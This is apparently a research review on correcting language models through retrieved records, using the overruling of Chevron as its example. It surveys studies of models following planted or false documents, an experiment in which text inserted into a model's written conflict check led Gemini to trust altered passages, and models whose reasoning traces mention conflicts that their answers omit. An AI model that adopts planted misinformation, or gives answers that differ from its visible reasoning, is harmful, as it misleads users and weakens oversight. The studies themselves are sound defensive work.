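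In a live conversation, the user has already read the answer, but the operator still controls what text the model receives next. The software could insert a note beside the earlier answer saying it was wrong, or leave that answer out of the text. It could also search using the last few messages together, which gives it another chance to find the record. Jeripity Venkata didn't test any of these repairs.

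### The effect of the operator's instruction

The wording of the task had an even larger effect than timing. Jeripity Venkata gave the five models 100 of the questions with the wrong sentence included and changed only the instruction. With an instruction to use only the document, all five followed it every time. With an instruction to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Gemini 12%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%.

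Jeripity Venkata suggests that operators could protect against planted misinformation by telling models to "verify claims against your own knowledge when the source is unverified". This could backfire for an operator who relies on corrections. The correction records exist because the model's own knowledge is wrong, so a prompt like this needs to exempt them explicitly. The prompt would probably have a smaller effect than the instruction in the experiment, which told the models outright not to use the document.

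### How memory and context compete inside the model

A language model chooses each word by giving every candidate a score, and both its training and its context contribute to the scores. In a simplified picture, let c be the support that the context gives the new answer and m the support that memory gives the old one. Then

ln( P(new) / P(old) ) = c − m

Jeripity Venkata's statistical analysis is consistent with this. After the models had given their own answers, their odds of following the sentence fell by a constant percentage with each tenfold increase in the film's page views. For Claude, the reduction was about 59%. If Claude followed the sentence 95% of the time for an obscure film, it would follow it 89% of the time for a film with ten times the views and 76% of the time for one with a hundred times the views.

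If Claude has already answered in the conversation, that answer adds to the support for the old claim. Claude's overall odds of following the sentence were about 110 to 1 when the sentence came before Claude's answer, and less than 6 to 1 when it came after.

Each layer of a model runs many attention calculations in parallel, called *attention heads*. Jeripity Venkata cites work that found some heads mainly carry information from the context and others mainly recall facts from training, although a head can do both. In other work he cites, models failed to use a document for two reasons. Some heads attended to the right passage but didn't carry its content into the answer, and the *feed-forward* parts of the network, which process each position in the text separately, added so much stored knowledge that it overrode the passage.

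Context can also make a model less likely to give an answer it learned in training, even without contradicting that answer. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT a single irrelevant passage with questions it had previously answered firmly. It gave its earlier answer only 10% of the time and chose "uncertain" 72% of the time, though the prompt's instruction to rely on the evidence may have contributed. An irrelevant record could similarly suppress a correct answer, which is another reason to avoid false activations.

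A stale document works against the correction because it supports the answer the model learned in training. When Xie and colleagues showed GPT-4 only passages that contradicted its original answer, it kept that answer 9% of the time. With one contradicting passage and one that agreed, it kept its answer 65% of the time. With two contradicting passages and one that agreed, it still kept its answer half the time.

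Stale opinions could therefore be a greater obstacle for the *Chevron* record than Shepard's experiments suggest. Shepard used invented facts, so the model had no memory of the outdated version. However, this test used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may weigh the passages differently.

### Documents that contradict expert knowledge

Models can be more resistant when they know the subject well. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, tested false claims about health, psychology and economics. From 150 exam questions, they kept 86 that were suitable and that each of five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote documents supporting a plausible wrong answer. In one example, a man with a stab wound needs doctors to drain fluid from around his heart, but the document recommends draining the space around his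 lungs.

In a multiple-choice version of the test, the models usually adopted the document's answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often. Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All five were harder to mislead on an older benchmark, FaithEval, whose claims are more obviously false.

GPT and Claude seem to have followed the contradicting text less often in Luo and colleagues' tests than in Jeripity Venkata's, where the sentence came first. The model versions and format also differed, but one likely reason is that Luo and colleagues used only facts that every model reliably got right. Without a document, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 52% of Jeripity Venkata's questions correctly. An outdated rule may be as hard to override as a true one, so 97–100% could be too high an estimate of uptake for *Chevron*.

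Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model had learned in training. GPT-5.4's responses did so most often. Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer, although some from Gemini and Qwen mentioned it and still gave the document's answer.

The *reasoning trace*, the working that some models write before answering, often differed from the answer. With Gemini and the two open models, the conflict came up considerably more often in the reasoning than in the explanation given to the user. With Claude, it came up more often in the explanation.

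Luo and colleagues also asked the models to use the documents in realistic tasks, such as updating study notes or an emergency department's protocol. Claude refused more often than the others. GPT-5.4 usually completed the task, and it corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Across the models, nearly all responses flagged the conflict when the documents were least plausible, but about 25% did when they were most plausible.

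If the record is right, a model that follows it without mentioning the conflict does little harm, because the user still gets the correct answer. But it makes sense for staff to log the conflicts that the model does flag, since a record that is flagged repeatedly may be wrong or badly worded. The logs should include the model's reasoning where the operator can see it, because some models mention the conflict only there.

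### When following is a success and when it is a failure

Almost all the statements that contradicted the model's training in these experiments were false. A model that follows 99% of them would probably follow an operator's true corrections, but it would also repeat the error in a mistaken record or a planted web page.

Suppose that, whenever a record contradicts the model, one of them is right. Let q be the share of these records that are wrong, and f the rate at which the model follows records, whether right or wrong. Then

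P(right) = (1 − q) × f + q × (1 − f)

If 5% of the records that contradict the model are wrong, a model that follows 99% of them is right 94% of the time, and one that follows 85% is right 81.5% of the time. Following these records more often improves accuracy as long as fewer than half of them are wrong. That should be true of a store that staff have checked, but may not be true of pages from the open web.

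To do better than this, a model would have to follow true records more often than false ones, but it can't distinguish them using its memory alone. An announcement that the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* would have been false in 2023 and true in July 2024, yet a model trained before either date would have the same memory to compare it with both times. The model needs other evidence, such as the date or access to the court's opinion.

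Plausibility is an imperfect substitute for that evidence. Judging by it may help a model reject absurd claims like the one about the Assyrian king, but the model would still accept a convincing false document. It might also reject a surprising but true correction, such as the end of a forty-year-old doctrine applied in thousands of pages of its training data.

### Prompting a model to check the record

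One way to make models more selective is to have them compare each document with what they already know. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied *context compliance*, in which a model follows a retrieved text that contradicts what it learned in training. As a worst case, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and supplied the misconception as the only document. The model answered 15% correctly. They didn't test the same questions without a document, so it isn't clear how many of the errors the document caused.

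They then used a prompt that makes the model write out its own answer and the answer the document implies, check whether the two differ, identify the disputed claim, and choose between the answers. They tested the prompt on 2,250 questions, each with an accurate passage and an altered one.

| Method, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Altered passages | Sound passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 63.0% | 84.9% |
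| Explicit conflict check | 78.1% | 67.2% |

The check raised accuracy by 15.1 points on altered passages and lowered it by 17.7 on sound ones, so it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the passages were false. The model's own knowledge was also unreliable, since it answered only about 45% of the questions correctly without a document. Many of the sound passages probably contained facts that the model didn't know or had wrong, much as correction records do.

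The written comparison doesn't always determine the answer, either. The researchers inserted into it the claim that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the context completely. Gemini's accuracy on altered passages fell from 78% to 28%, but the accuracy of three Claude models hardly changed. An operator therefore can't assume that such a comparison shows why the model gave its answer.

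Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found a steeper trade-off in three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Setiawan prompted the models to decline to answer if the context didn't contain enough information. They still answered 41.6% of questions when one passage supported a wrong answer, because the context seemed to contain enough information.

Setiawan then had the software withhold the answer if it differed from one that the model had given confidently without documents. This cut the 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also cut the share of questions answered from good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%. The main problem for an operator is that such a check would block a correction whenever the model is confident in its error, which is when the correction is most needed.

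### Training a model to rely on documents selectively

Training may achieve a better balance than prompting. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, studied how models use suggested plans for solving a task. Misleading plans lowered the scores of three recent models by 2 to 43 percentage points on all four kinds of task tested.

The researchers then trained smaller models to succeed despite misleading plans. They first used supervised training, in which the model is shown a bad plan and learns to imitate a correct solution. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching the right result by any route. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 30 competition mathematics problems.

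| Training | No plan | Good plan | Bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| Supervised | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% |

Supervised training made bad plans much less harmful but also stopped good plans from helping. Reinforcement learning restored the benefit of good plans but removed about half of the added resistance to bad ones. With only 30 problems, each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so the differences are uncertain.

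A further experiment is closer to retrieval-based correction. The same models, without extra training, answered questions using a stored summary that was either reliable or corrupted. They could check the summary by searching the archive of original records.

| Training | No summary | Reliable summary | Corrupted summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 95.6% | 10.0% |
| Supervised | 28.9% | 92.2% | 14.4% |
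| Supervised, then reinforcement | 25.6% | 94.4% | 13.3% |

The trained models still made good use of reliable summaries, so they hadn't simply learned to distrust stored text. But with corrupted summaries they gained only three or four points and still did worse than with no summary at all. After both stages of training, the model searched the archive in 74% of trials with a corrupted summary, up from 66% before training, but the extra checking led to few additional right answers.

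Until models are better at this, an operator can make the distinction for them. Staff can check each record against its source before storing it, and the software can label reviewed records so that the instruction to follow them doesn't cover other documents. The *Chevron* record already names *Loper Bright* and gives its date. If that date is later than the model's training data, it explains why the record contradicts what the model learned, and an assistant with access to court opinions can look up the case.

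## Whether the consequences of a correction follow

A model can accept the *Chevron* record and still wrongly answer a question that the record doesn't answer directly. The fifth premise is that the correction changes those answers too. A test on paraphrases can't establish this, because a paraphrase such as "Is *Chevron* deference still good law?" asks for the corrected fact in other words. The question about the wildlife agency names neither the doctrine nor the case, so the model has to recognize that a general rule about courts and agencies decides the answer, then apply the current version of that rule.

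Many tests of corrections include reworded questions but no questions about the correction's consequences. In one such test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of the reworded questions in line with the correction when it used a retriever trained by Nafee and colleagues.

A correction can fail to reach a consequence because the search misses the record, which may happen when the question shares few words with it. Even when the search finds the record, the model may not combine it with the other facts that the answer needs. The revised *Chevron* record lists a question close to the wildlife question, so the search will probably find the record for that question. It may still miss the record when a lawyer asks for an outline of a brief defending a new regulation, and the outline would then follow the old rule.

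### Six kinds of consequence

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) sorts the effects of a correction into six kinds and introduces a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test them. One invented example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Four of the tests check that the answers that should change do, and two check that other answers stay the same.

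The researchers put the new fact directly in GPT-3's prompt, so the results show whether the model could use a correction, but not whether software could find it. They kept only questions for which GPT-3 could already state the other facts involved.

| What the test checks | Example | Recent facts | Random subjects | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical implications | Nicholas now has Prince as a sibling. | 33% | 69% | 31% |
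| A further fact about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's. | 100% | 83% | 86% |
| The same fact, reached from another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Nicholas. | 91% | 90% | 66% |
| Another name for the subject | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson now include Nicholas. | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Other answers that remain true | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling. | 100% | 100% | 100% |
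| Separate facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same. | 73% | 100% | 84% |

GPT-3 was good at combining two facts but poor at drawing logical implications. It declined to answer 49 of 100 sampled questions about implications. The prompt began with "Imagine that", which may have encouraged answers such as "unknown". Declining is less harmful than stating the old rule, but the user still gets no answer.

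The wildlife question is closest to the first row, since it applies a general rule to a particular case. The question about the 2005 decision belongs in the fifth row, because that decision generally still stands. GPT-3 is several generations old, and current models should do better. An operator can still use the six kinds as a checklist when testing a correction.

### How MeLLo checks each step

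*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced the standard benchmark for multi-hop questions about corrected facts. In one example, a correction makes Rishi Sunak the UK Prime Minister, which should also change the answer to who is married to the Prime Minister. The same paper proposed a retrieval method, MeLLo, that splits a question into parts and checks each part against the stored corrections. For this example, it would work as follows:

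1. The model writes the first sub-question, "Who is the British Prime Minister?"
2. It answers from its weights, perhaps with "Boris Johnson".
3. The software searches the corrections with the sub-question and returns the closest match, which gives Rishi Sunak.
4. The model judges whether the match contradicts its answer. If so, it adopts the corrected answer, and otherwise it keeps its own.
5. It writes the next sub-question, "Who is married to Rishi Sunak?", and repeats the process until it reaches the final answer.

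The search in step 3 returns a correction even when none applies, so step 4 also has to filter out irrelevant ones.

The two points of failure can be measured separately. MeLLo retrieved all the needed corrections in 88.1% of cases, but only 59.7% as the memory grew. When it had retrieved everything, it reached the right answer 73.1% of the time. If that rate held for every memory size, the share of cases in which MeLLo both found and used the corrections would be

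0.881 × 0.731 ≈ 0.64 with a small memory

0.597 × 0.731 ≈ 0.44 with a large one

*MQuAKE* also scores generously, asking each question in three wordings and counting the case as correct if the model gets any of them right. A user normally asks only once. If a method gets 60% of cases right, its accuracy on individual questions could be anywhere from 20%, if it gets only one wording right in each of those cases, to 60%, if it gets all three right.

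### Errors in the benchmark

Some of the benchmark's answers were wrong. Its corrections are mostly invented, and a correction written for one question can change the answer to another. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that this had happened to 998 of the 3,000 cases in the most widely used version when all the corrections were applied together. Removing those cases left a cleaner set of 2,002.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, audited the benchmark in more detail. For example, one correction makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, but another question that depends on his citizenship still has the old answer marked as correct. When corrections from 100 cases were applied together, such conflicts affected 67% of all cases in the 3,000-question version and 76% in a smaller set based on real changes. Most studies avoided this problem by testing only the questions whose answers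 were supposed to change, so they could not detect when a method damaged other answers.

Another 672 cases had incomplete questions. In one case, the question was supposed to ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but all three wordings asked about Mohler's own religion, so a correction about the employer could not affect the answer.

After repairing the benchmark, Zhong and colleagues retested most of the published methods. They found that many relied on peculiarities of the original dataset, and that existing methods often retrieved an unrelated correction for a sub-question that needed none. Splitting a question into sub-questions therefore creates more chances to retrieve a correction that doesn't apply.

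### Edit skipping

In *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explained one reason for the remaining failures, which they call *edit skipping*. Suppose the store contains a correction naming Donald Trump as US president, and a user asks where the First Lady was born. The model may ask "Who is the First Lady of the United States?" as a single sub-question and answer it from memory. That question doesn't closely match the correction about the president, so the software may never retrieve the correction.

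A model can also miss a correction by splitting a question too finely. One stored correction gives France as the country where *Danse Macabre* was created. Given a question about the work's country of origin, a model might look up who wrote it and then the writer's country, and the correction answers neither of those questions.

Their method, IRAKE, searches the corrections before splitting the question. The model picks the most helpful result and is given the question it answers, such as "Who is the president of the USA?", but not the new answer. The researchers withhold the answer at this stage because a fact that contradicts the model's memory could disrupt its reasoning. The model then splits the original question using that question as a guide, and the software searches again for each part. If the guided steps don't lead to a correction, IRAKE goes back and tries without the guide.

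The table shows results on the cleaner set of 2,002 cases. Each cell gives two scores, the first with only one case's corrections in the store and the second with all the corrections in it. PokeMQA, another method that splits questions, uses a separate classifier to decide whether a correction applies.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 36.6% / 14.3% | 46.4% / 34.9% | 33.2% / 17.2% |
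| PokeMQA | 48.2% / 36.8% | 51.4% / 44.8% | 51.2% / 34.7% |
| IRAKE | 65.3% / 55.2% | 56.3% / 50.5% | 56.3% / 46.8% |

IRAKE did best with every model, but with the full store it still failed on about half the cases, even though one right answer out of three counted as a success. Some of those failures may come from flaws in the benchmark, because the filter that produced the cleaner set removed conflicting answers but didn't target incomplete questions.

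A right final answer doesn't always show that the correction worked. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced a stricter measure that also requires every intermediate answer to be right. By that measure, MeLLo's score with GPT-4o-mini and the full store falls from 17.2% to 5.4%, and IRAKE's falls from 46.8% to 42.1%.

Questions that take more steps are harder because each step can fail. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the assistant answers a two-step question correctly 81% of the time and a four-step question 66% of the time.

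The *Chevron* record already contains questions that could guide the assistant. Before the assistant outlines a brief, the software could show it the question "Must a court accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute?" to prompt it to check the rule it plans to rely on. The first search still has to connect the request for a brief with the record, but the match can be loose because the model judges the results.

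### Planning before reading the correction

Even if retrieval finds the correction, reading it can disrupt the model's reasoning. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, compared the steps that Llama-3.1-8B took on 300 multi-hop questions before and after a correction. The correction changed the facts but not the relations linking them, so the steps should have been the same. On a scale where 1 means identical steps, none of the four existing methods they tested scored above 0.65. After reading a surprising fact, the model sometimes stopped early or tried to resolve the contradiction.

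Their alternative, DecKER, has the model plan the whole answer with blanks in place of facts. For "What is the occupation of the spouse of the author of *Three Sisters*?", the plan leaves blanks for the author, the spouse and the occupation. Each blank has a label such as "person", so the model knows what kind of answer belongs there. The software then searches for a correction for each blank. It accepts the best match, d₁, if

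S(d₁) > α and S(d₁) − S(d₂) > β

where S is the similarity score, d₂ is the second-best match, and α and β are fixed thresholds. The correction must therefore match well and also stand out from the others. If only one condition holds, the model decides whether the correction applies. When no correction applies, the model fills the blank from its own knowledge.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the basic version of DecKER got 57.8% of the 3,000 benchmark cases right, compared with 11.0% for MeLLo. On RippleEdits questions about popular subjects, it scored 46.6% and MeLLo scored 25.8%. On a sample of 300 cases with GPT-4o-mini, DecKER scored 69.7%, a method that searches a graph of linked facts scored 67.0%, and MeLLo scored 11.0%. MeLLo did better with GPT-4o-mini in the tests by Liu and colleagues, so its scores depend heavily on the setup.

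DecKER might work less well for *Chevron*. In these benchmarks, a correction changes a fact used in the plan but not the plan's steps. *Loper Bright* changed the steps. Under the old rule, a lawyer would plan to show that the statute is ambiguous and then that the agency's reading is permissible. Now the lawyer has to show that the agency's reading is the best one. A model that plans from its outdated knowledge may write the old two-step argument, and filling in the blanks correctly would not fix the plan. Retrieving the record before planning is probably safer for corrections to a rule or procedure.

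### Training a model to reason with corrections

Training can teach a model to use corrections in general, so it needs no further training for each new fact. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, CoT2Edit, in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They had a language model write step-by-step solutions to questions whose answers depended on a correction, and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. They trained smaller models to imitate these solutions, then used reinforcement learning to reward right answers in the required format. After training, the software retrieves the closest correction and the model reasons from it.

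Three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters scored about 92% on multi-hop questions from the MQuAKE benchmark. A method that gives the model the correction and worked examples, without any training, scored 64–65%.

These results mostly concern the second point of failure. Fu and colleagues measure multi-hop accuracy when the model has the supporting facts, so the 92% doesn't show how often the search would find them. The training data also included about 2,000 other cases from the same benchmark. The researchers removed overlapping facts from the test, but the models had still been trained on very similar questions.

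The training also weakened locality. On zsRE, the models gave the expected answers to 73–86% of questions outside a correction's scope, compared with 100% for the same models without the training. An operator would have to weigh that loss against the better reasoning. The initial training requires access to the model's weights, which operators who rent a model usually don't have.

### Agents that search repeatedly

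A capable agent might solve this problem by searching several times. While outlining the brief, it could look up the law on judicial review, find the *Chevron* record and revise its argument. Ordinary retrieval searches only once, and on WikiBigEdit, a large benchmark of real updates, it returned both needed facts for only about 10% of multi-hop questions.

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) offers indirect evidence that repeated access to stored facts helps the consequences of a correction follow. Niu changed one fact in small models trained on an artificial set of facts. In models with a memory that they reread at several stages, 71–96% of the two-step answers that depended on that fact changed correctly, compared with at most 30% in models without such a memory. But the memory was inside the network, and Niu states that the experiment doesn't test retrieval systems.

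The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in *When Context Changes* suggest that newer models are also likely to be better at using what they find, although that test didn't require combining facts. Shepard's two-hop results came from a small 2024 model, so they probably underestimate what a current agent could do.

It is less clear that an agent would search for the right thing. MeLLo searches after every sub-question, even when the model is confident in its answer, and it still skipped corrections. An agent that chooses when to search could skip more, because it may not check a rule it treats as settled. Someone preparing the brief might search for the wildlife statute and recent cases about the species but assume they already know the standard of review.

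More searches can't compensate for this. Suppose that in 30% of conversations the agent never thinks to check the rule. In the rest, it searches for the rule three times, and each search has an independent 50% chance of finding the record. The overall chance of finding it is

0.7 × (1 − 0.5³) ≈ 0.61

Unlimited searches would raise this only to 70%. If the agent checked the rule in every conversation, three searches would be enough to raise it to 87.5%.

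An operator could therefore instruct the agent to list the rules that its draft relies on and search the corrections for each. The outline of the brief would include "courts accept a permissible agency reading", which closely matches the wrong claim in the *Chevron* record. These searches add delay and cause more false activations. If each search has a 1% chance of returning a record that doesn't apply, ten independent searches have a 9.6% chance of returning at least one.

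GPT-4o-mini, the strongest commercial model in the multi-hop tests above, dates from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a current agent would succeed. Operators should test their own agent on questions that don't mention the corrected rule, and check both its answers and its search log. When an answer is wrong, the log shows whether the agent never searched for the record or found it and misused it.

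### Working out consequences in advance

The operator can work out some of a correction's consequences when storing it, so that the assistant doesn't have to find them all. *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAID, a system that does this for collections of short, related entries. When an expert edits one entry, a language model infers what the expert meant to change. It then drafts a correction to the underlying fact, searches for other entries that depend on that fact, and rewrites them. The expert has to approve each stage.

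The researchers tested RAID on RxTerms, a public collection of drug names built from parts such as ingredients and dose forms. GPT-5-mini wrote the reference descriptions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash inserted errors into 240 descriptions of ingredients. The researchers then gave RAID the corrections as if an expert had made them. A correction to an ingredient's description should affect every product containing that ingredient, unless it changes only the wording and not the meaning.

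RAID classified the type of change correctly in 239 of the 240 edits. Of the 160 edits that should have affected other entries, it misclassified one as a change of wording and searched for the consequences of the other 159. It found all 2,744 affected products, but it also retrieved 139 that it should not have.

Six edits caused all 139 errors, because RAID matched parts of words. A correction to tretinoin also retrieved products containing isotretinoin, a different drug. A correction to rutin retrieved ibrutinib, zanubrutinib and acalabrutinib. The model then rewrote 115 descriptions that had been correct. A later step was supposed to skip entries that needed no change, but it did so for only one of the six edits.

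Matching whole words would probably have prevented these errors, but any mistake in tracing consequences can damage many correct entries. In this test, there were about 19 per faulty edit. In normal use, an expert would see the proposed changes before RAID applied them. But four semiconductor specialists who tried the system on their own company's data found it slow to review proposals one by one, and they worried about how far a change would reach. Reviewers under time pressure might approve a batch without checking every entry.

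The drug test was also easier than finding the consequences of a legal ruling, because every affected product had the ingredient's name in its own name, but a request for a brief doesn't have to mention *Chevron*. The semiconductor specialists similarly asked for corrections to spread between entries related in meaning, which RAID doesn't support. The tretinoin mistake could also happen in a legal search. *Loper Bright* didn't overrule *Auer* deference, a separate doctrine about agencies' readings of their own regulations, but a search for "deference" might retrieve entries on it.

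In the *Chevron* example, staff could ask a language model to draft a list of tasks and questions affected by the ruling that overruled it, then have a lawyer check the list. One entry might explain how to defend a regulation in a brief under the new rule. The lawyer would also need to reject false consequences, such as the claim that overruling *Chevron* overturned the 2005 decision.

The number of possible questions is unlimited, so this works best for consequences that come up often or would be harmful to get wrong. If the general rule answers a question, staff can add the question as another search key for the original record, so there is still only one text to maintain. A consequence that needs its own explanation, such as the advice about briefs, can have a separate record linked to the original, so that staff can find every dependent record if the law changes again.

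## Keeping the store correct as it grows

Links between records help only if someone notices when a record is wrong. The sixth premise is that retrieval-based correction keeps working as the store grows. A larger store produces more mistaken matches, as calculated earlier, and its records need upkeep. Records may contradict each other, go out of date, or be wrong from the start. They may also lose their source or conditions when someone shortens them.

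### Records that contradict each other

Suppose a lawyer records in 2024 that decisions relying on *Chevron* generally stand. In 2026 a colleague reads about a challenge to one of them and adds a record that such decisions are open to dispute. Both statements are defensible, but the assistant's answer about the 2005 decision may depend on which record the search ranks first.

The usual way to prevent this is to replace the old record instead of adding another. *TASK Memory* (2026) describes a procedure in which a keyword search finds the two active records closest to a new statement. The model then judges whether the statement gives a new value for the same fact or concerns a different one. If it gives a new value, the software retires the old record. Checking only close matches keeps the work manageable, since comparing every pair in a store of 10,000 records would take about 50 million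 comparisons.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured the benefit of replacing records, using 468 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Each cell below gives the share of questions that Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly, then the share for GLM-4.6.

| What the software does with old versions | No dates shown | Year shown with each statement |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them and ranks by similarity | 56% / 61% | 96% / 96% |
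| Keeps them but moves the newer of the top two to first place | 33% / 68% | 96% / 94% |
| Replaces them | 98% / 97% | 98% / 97% |

Without dates, the models often used an old statement even when the current one ranked first. When the year was shown, keeping all the statements worked almost as well as replacing the old ones. However, the newest statement in this test was always the right one. Murshed left out ambiguous updates, like the two lawyers' records, and corrections that mark an earlier statement as wrong.

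A single outdated record left in the store can sharply reduce accuracy. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that later ones replaced earlier ones. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 88% for Qwen3-14B. Many of the obsolete statements were true in the real world and the updates were invented, so the models' training probably favored the old answers, as it would for *Chevron*.

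Software can replace an old record only if it can match it to the new record about the same fact. When Murshed's software matched records by a person's or organization's full name, the search ranked the current version first for 97% of questions. That share fell to 17% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Allowing approximate spelling raised it to 71%, and also doing so for the name in the question raised it to 83%. Records about the same fact can share even less wording, as when one refers to "*Loper Bright*" and another to "agency deference". Staff can avoid the problem by giving each fact an identifier and looking for existing records before writing a new one.

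Retiring old records is safer than deleting them. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a system in which a model may rewrite or delete stored facts whenever a new one arrives. It worked very well when GLM-4.6 made the decisions. But Qwen2.5-14B deleted facts about people and organizations that the new fact didn't mention, and the search no longer returned any version of 13% of the facts tested.

A retired record must also stay out of ordinary searches. Graphiti, a widely used memory system, marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as invalid, but its default search did not filter out the marked facts. When Murshed added that filter, correct answers rose from 59% to 89%.

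No automatic rule would handle the two lawyers' records correctly, because neither record replaces the other. Someone has to merge them into one record stating that earlier decisions generally stand but courts may disagree about when to overturn one.

### Records that go out of date

If the shop that allows fourteen days for returns extended the period to twenty-one, its correction record would cause the assistant to give the wrong period. If the software deleted the record, the assistant might go back to the thirty days it learned in training, so an expired correction needs to be replaced rather than just removed.

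An expiry date is useful when staff know how long a fact will stay true, as with a holiday returns policy that ends on 31 January. Nobody knows when the law on agency deference will change again, so the *Chevron* record needs a review date instead. The software should compare these dates with the current date at each search. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) notes that a record of a past event can still have an "active" label, because the label doesn't change by itself.

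The number of checks needed to keep the store accurate depends on how staff schedule them. Suppose a store has 10,000 records and 500 of the facts change each year. If staff check every record once a year, a record stays wrong for six months on average after its fact changes, so about 250 are wrong at any time. Suppose also that 1,000 records on prices and officeholders account for 400 of the changes. Checking those every three months and the rest once a year takes 13,000 checks a year instead of 10,000, but reduces the number of wrong records to about 100.

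Scheduled reviews are slow to catch a sudden change, and the news of a change may not mention every record it affects. *Loper Bright*, for example, made advice about defending regulations out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice such indirect changes in long conversations. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers then asked the model whether the user still cycled, made a request that assumed they did, or asked for a commuting plan.

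Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55% of 1,200 such questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 16%. When both statements concerned the same fact, Gemini recognized the change 92% of the time if asked directly but only 30% if the question assumed the old fact. Both models are from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The test also involved personal circumstances, and people rarely announce changes in those as clearly as a court announces a ruling.

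Much of the difficulty arose when the software stored the new information. LightMem, one of the memory systems tested, found the old record in 60.5% of cases when the new statement arrived, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old records for updating. Chao and colleagues built a system that, when new information is stored, keeps, replaces or retires each affected record, or marks the fact as unknown. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 9% to 68%, but it did much worse on everyday tasks such as the commuting plan.

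A strong model can't fully make up for missing status labels. Mullick and Tüzün showed models a summary of a store with the values removed, then asked whether the store held a record that would be wrong to use for a given question. When the summary named only the facts with superseded records, Claude Opus 5 rated a store with a record that would be wrong to use above one without it 84% of the time (guessing would give 50%). This rose to 91% when the summary also named the retracted and expired facts.

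### Records that were wrong when written

A staff member who reads only the headline about *Loper Bright* might write that agencies now get no deference at all. The assistant would probably repeat this, since models adopt false updates about as readily as true ones.

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the stored records of an assistant that remembers conversations and images. For questions the assistant had answered correctly, they either removed the needed fact from the record (an omission) or changed it to a plausible wrong value (a distortion). As a control, they reordered the record's sentences without changing any facts. The table shows the percentage of answers that became wrong after the planted error minus the percentage that became wrong after the control.

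| Planted error | No other record or image gives the fact | Another record or image gives the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 59 | 5 |
| Distortion | 68 | 10 |

A second record therefore prevented most of the harm, but only because it was right. If one person copies a mistake into three records, the assistant can retrieve the same error from all three. Each extra record also has to be updated. For a store of corrections, having a second person write the check from the original source may be better than storing the fact twice.

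Asking the model to find these errors is not enough. In 97% of the wrong answers that followed a distortion, the evidence quoted was the altered record. When the researchers didn't tell the model that its answer was wrong, it found no problem in about two-thirds of these cases. Jiang and colleagues conclude that if every record repeats the same mistake, finding it probably requires information from outside the store.

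Staff can catch some mistakes by testing a record before adding it. For database queries and code, Pu and colleagues tried each proposed correction on a copy of the original situation and stored it only if the result improved by more than a set minimum. For a factual correction, staff can compare the assistant's accuracy with and without the record. Accuracy should clearly rise on questions inside the record's scope and not fall on those outside it. For the *Chevron* record, the test would include the wildlife question and the ones about 2010 and the 2005 decision. Someone other than the record's author should write the expected answers from the court's opinion, because an author who misunderstood the ruling would write a test that the faulty record passes.

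Some automatic tests for deciding what enters the store are unsuitable for corrections. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) queries the model several times about a candidate fact and stores it only if the average support is high enough. This may keep out facts that the model invented once. But if the model consistently treats *Chevron* as current law, the test could reject the correction because the model's answers don't support it.

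If staff suspect part of a record is wrong, it may be safer to remove that part while they check. In 10 of 12 comparisons in Wang and colleagues' study of suggested plans, recent models did worse with a plan that turned misleading partway through than with the same plan cut short.

### Records that lose their source

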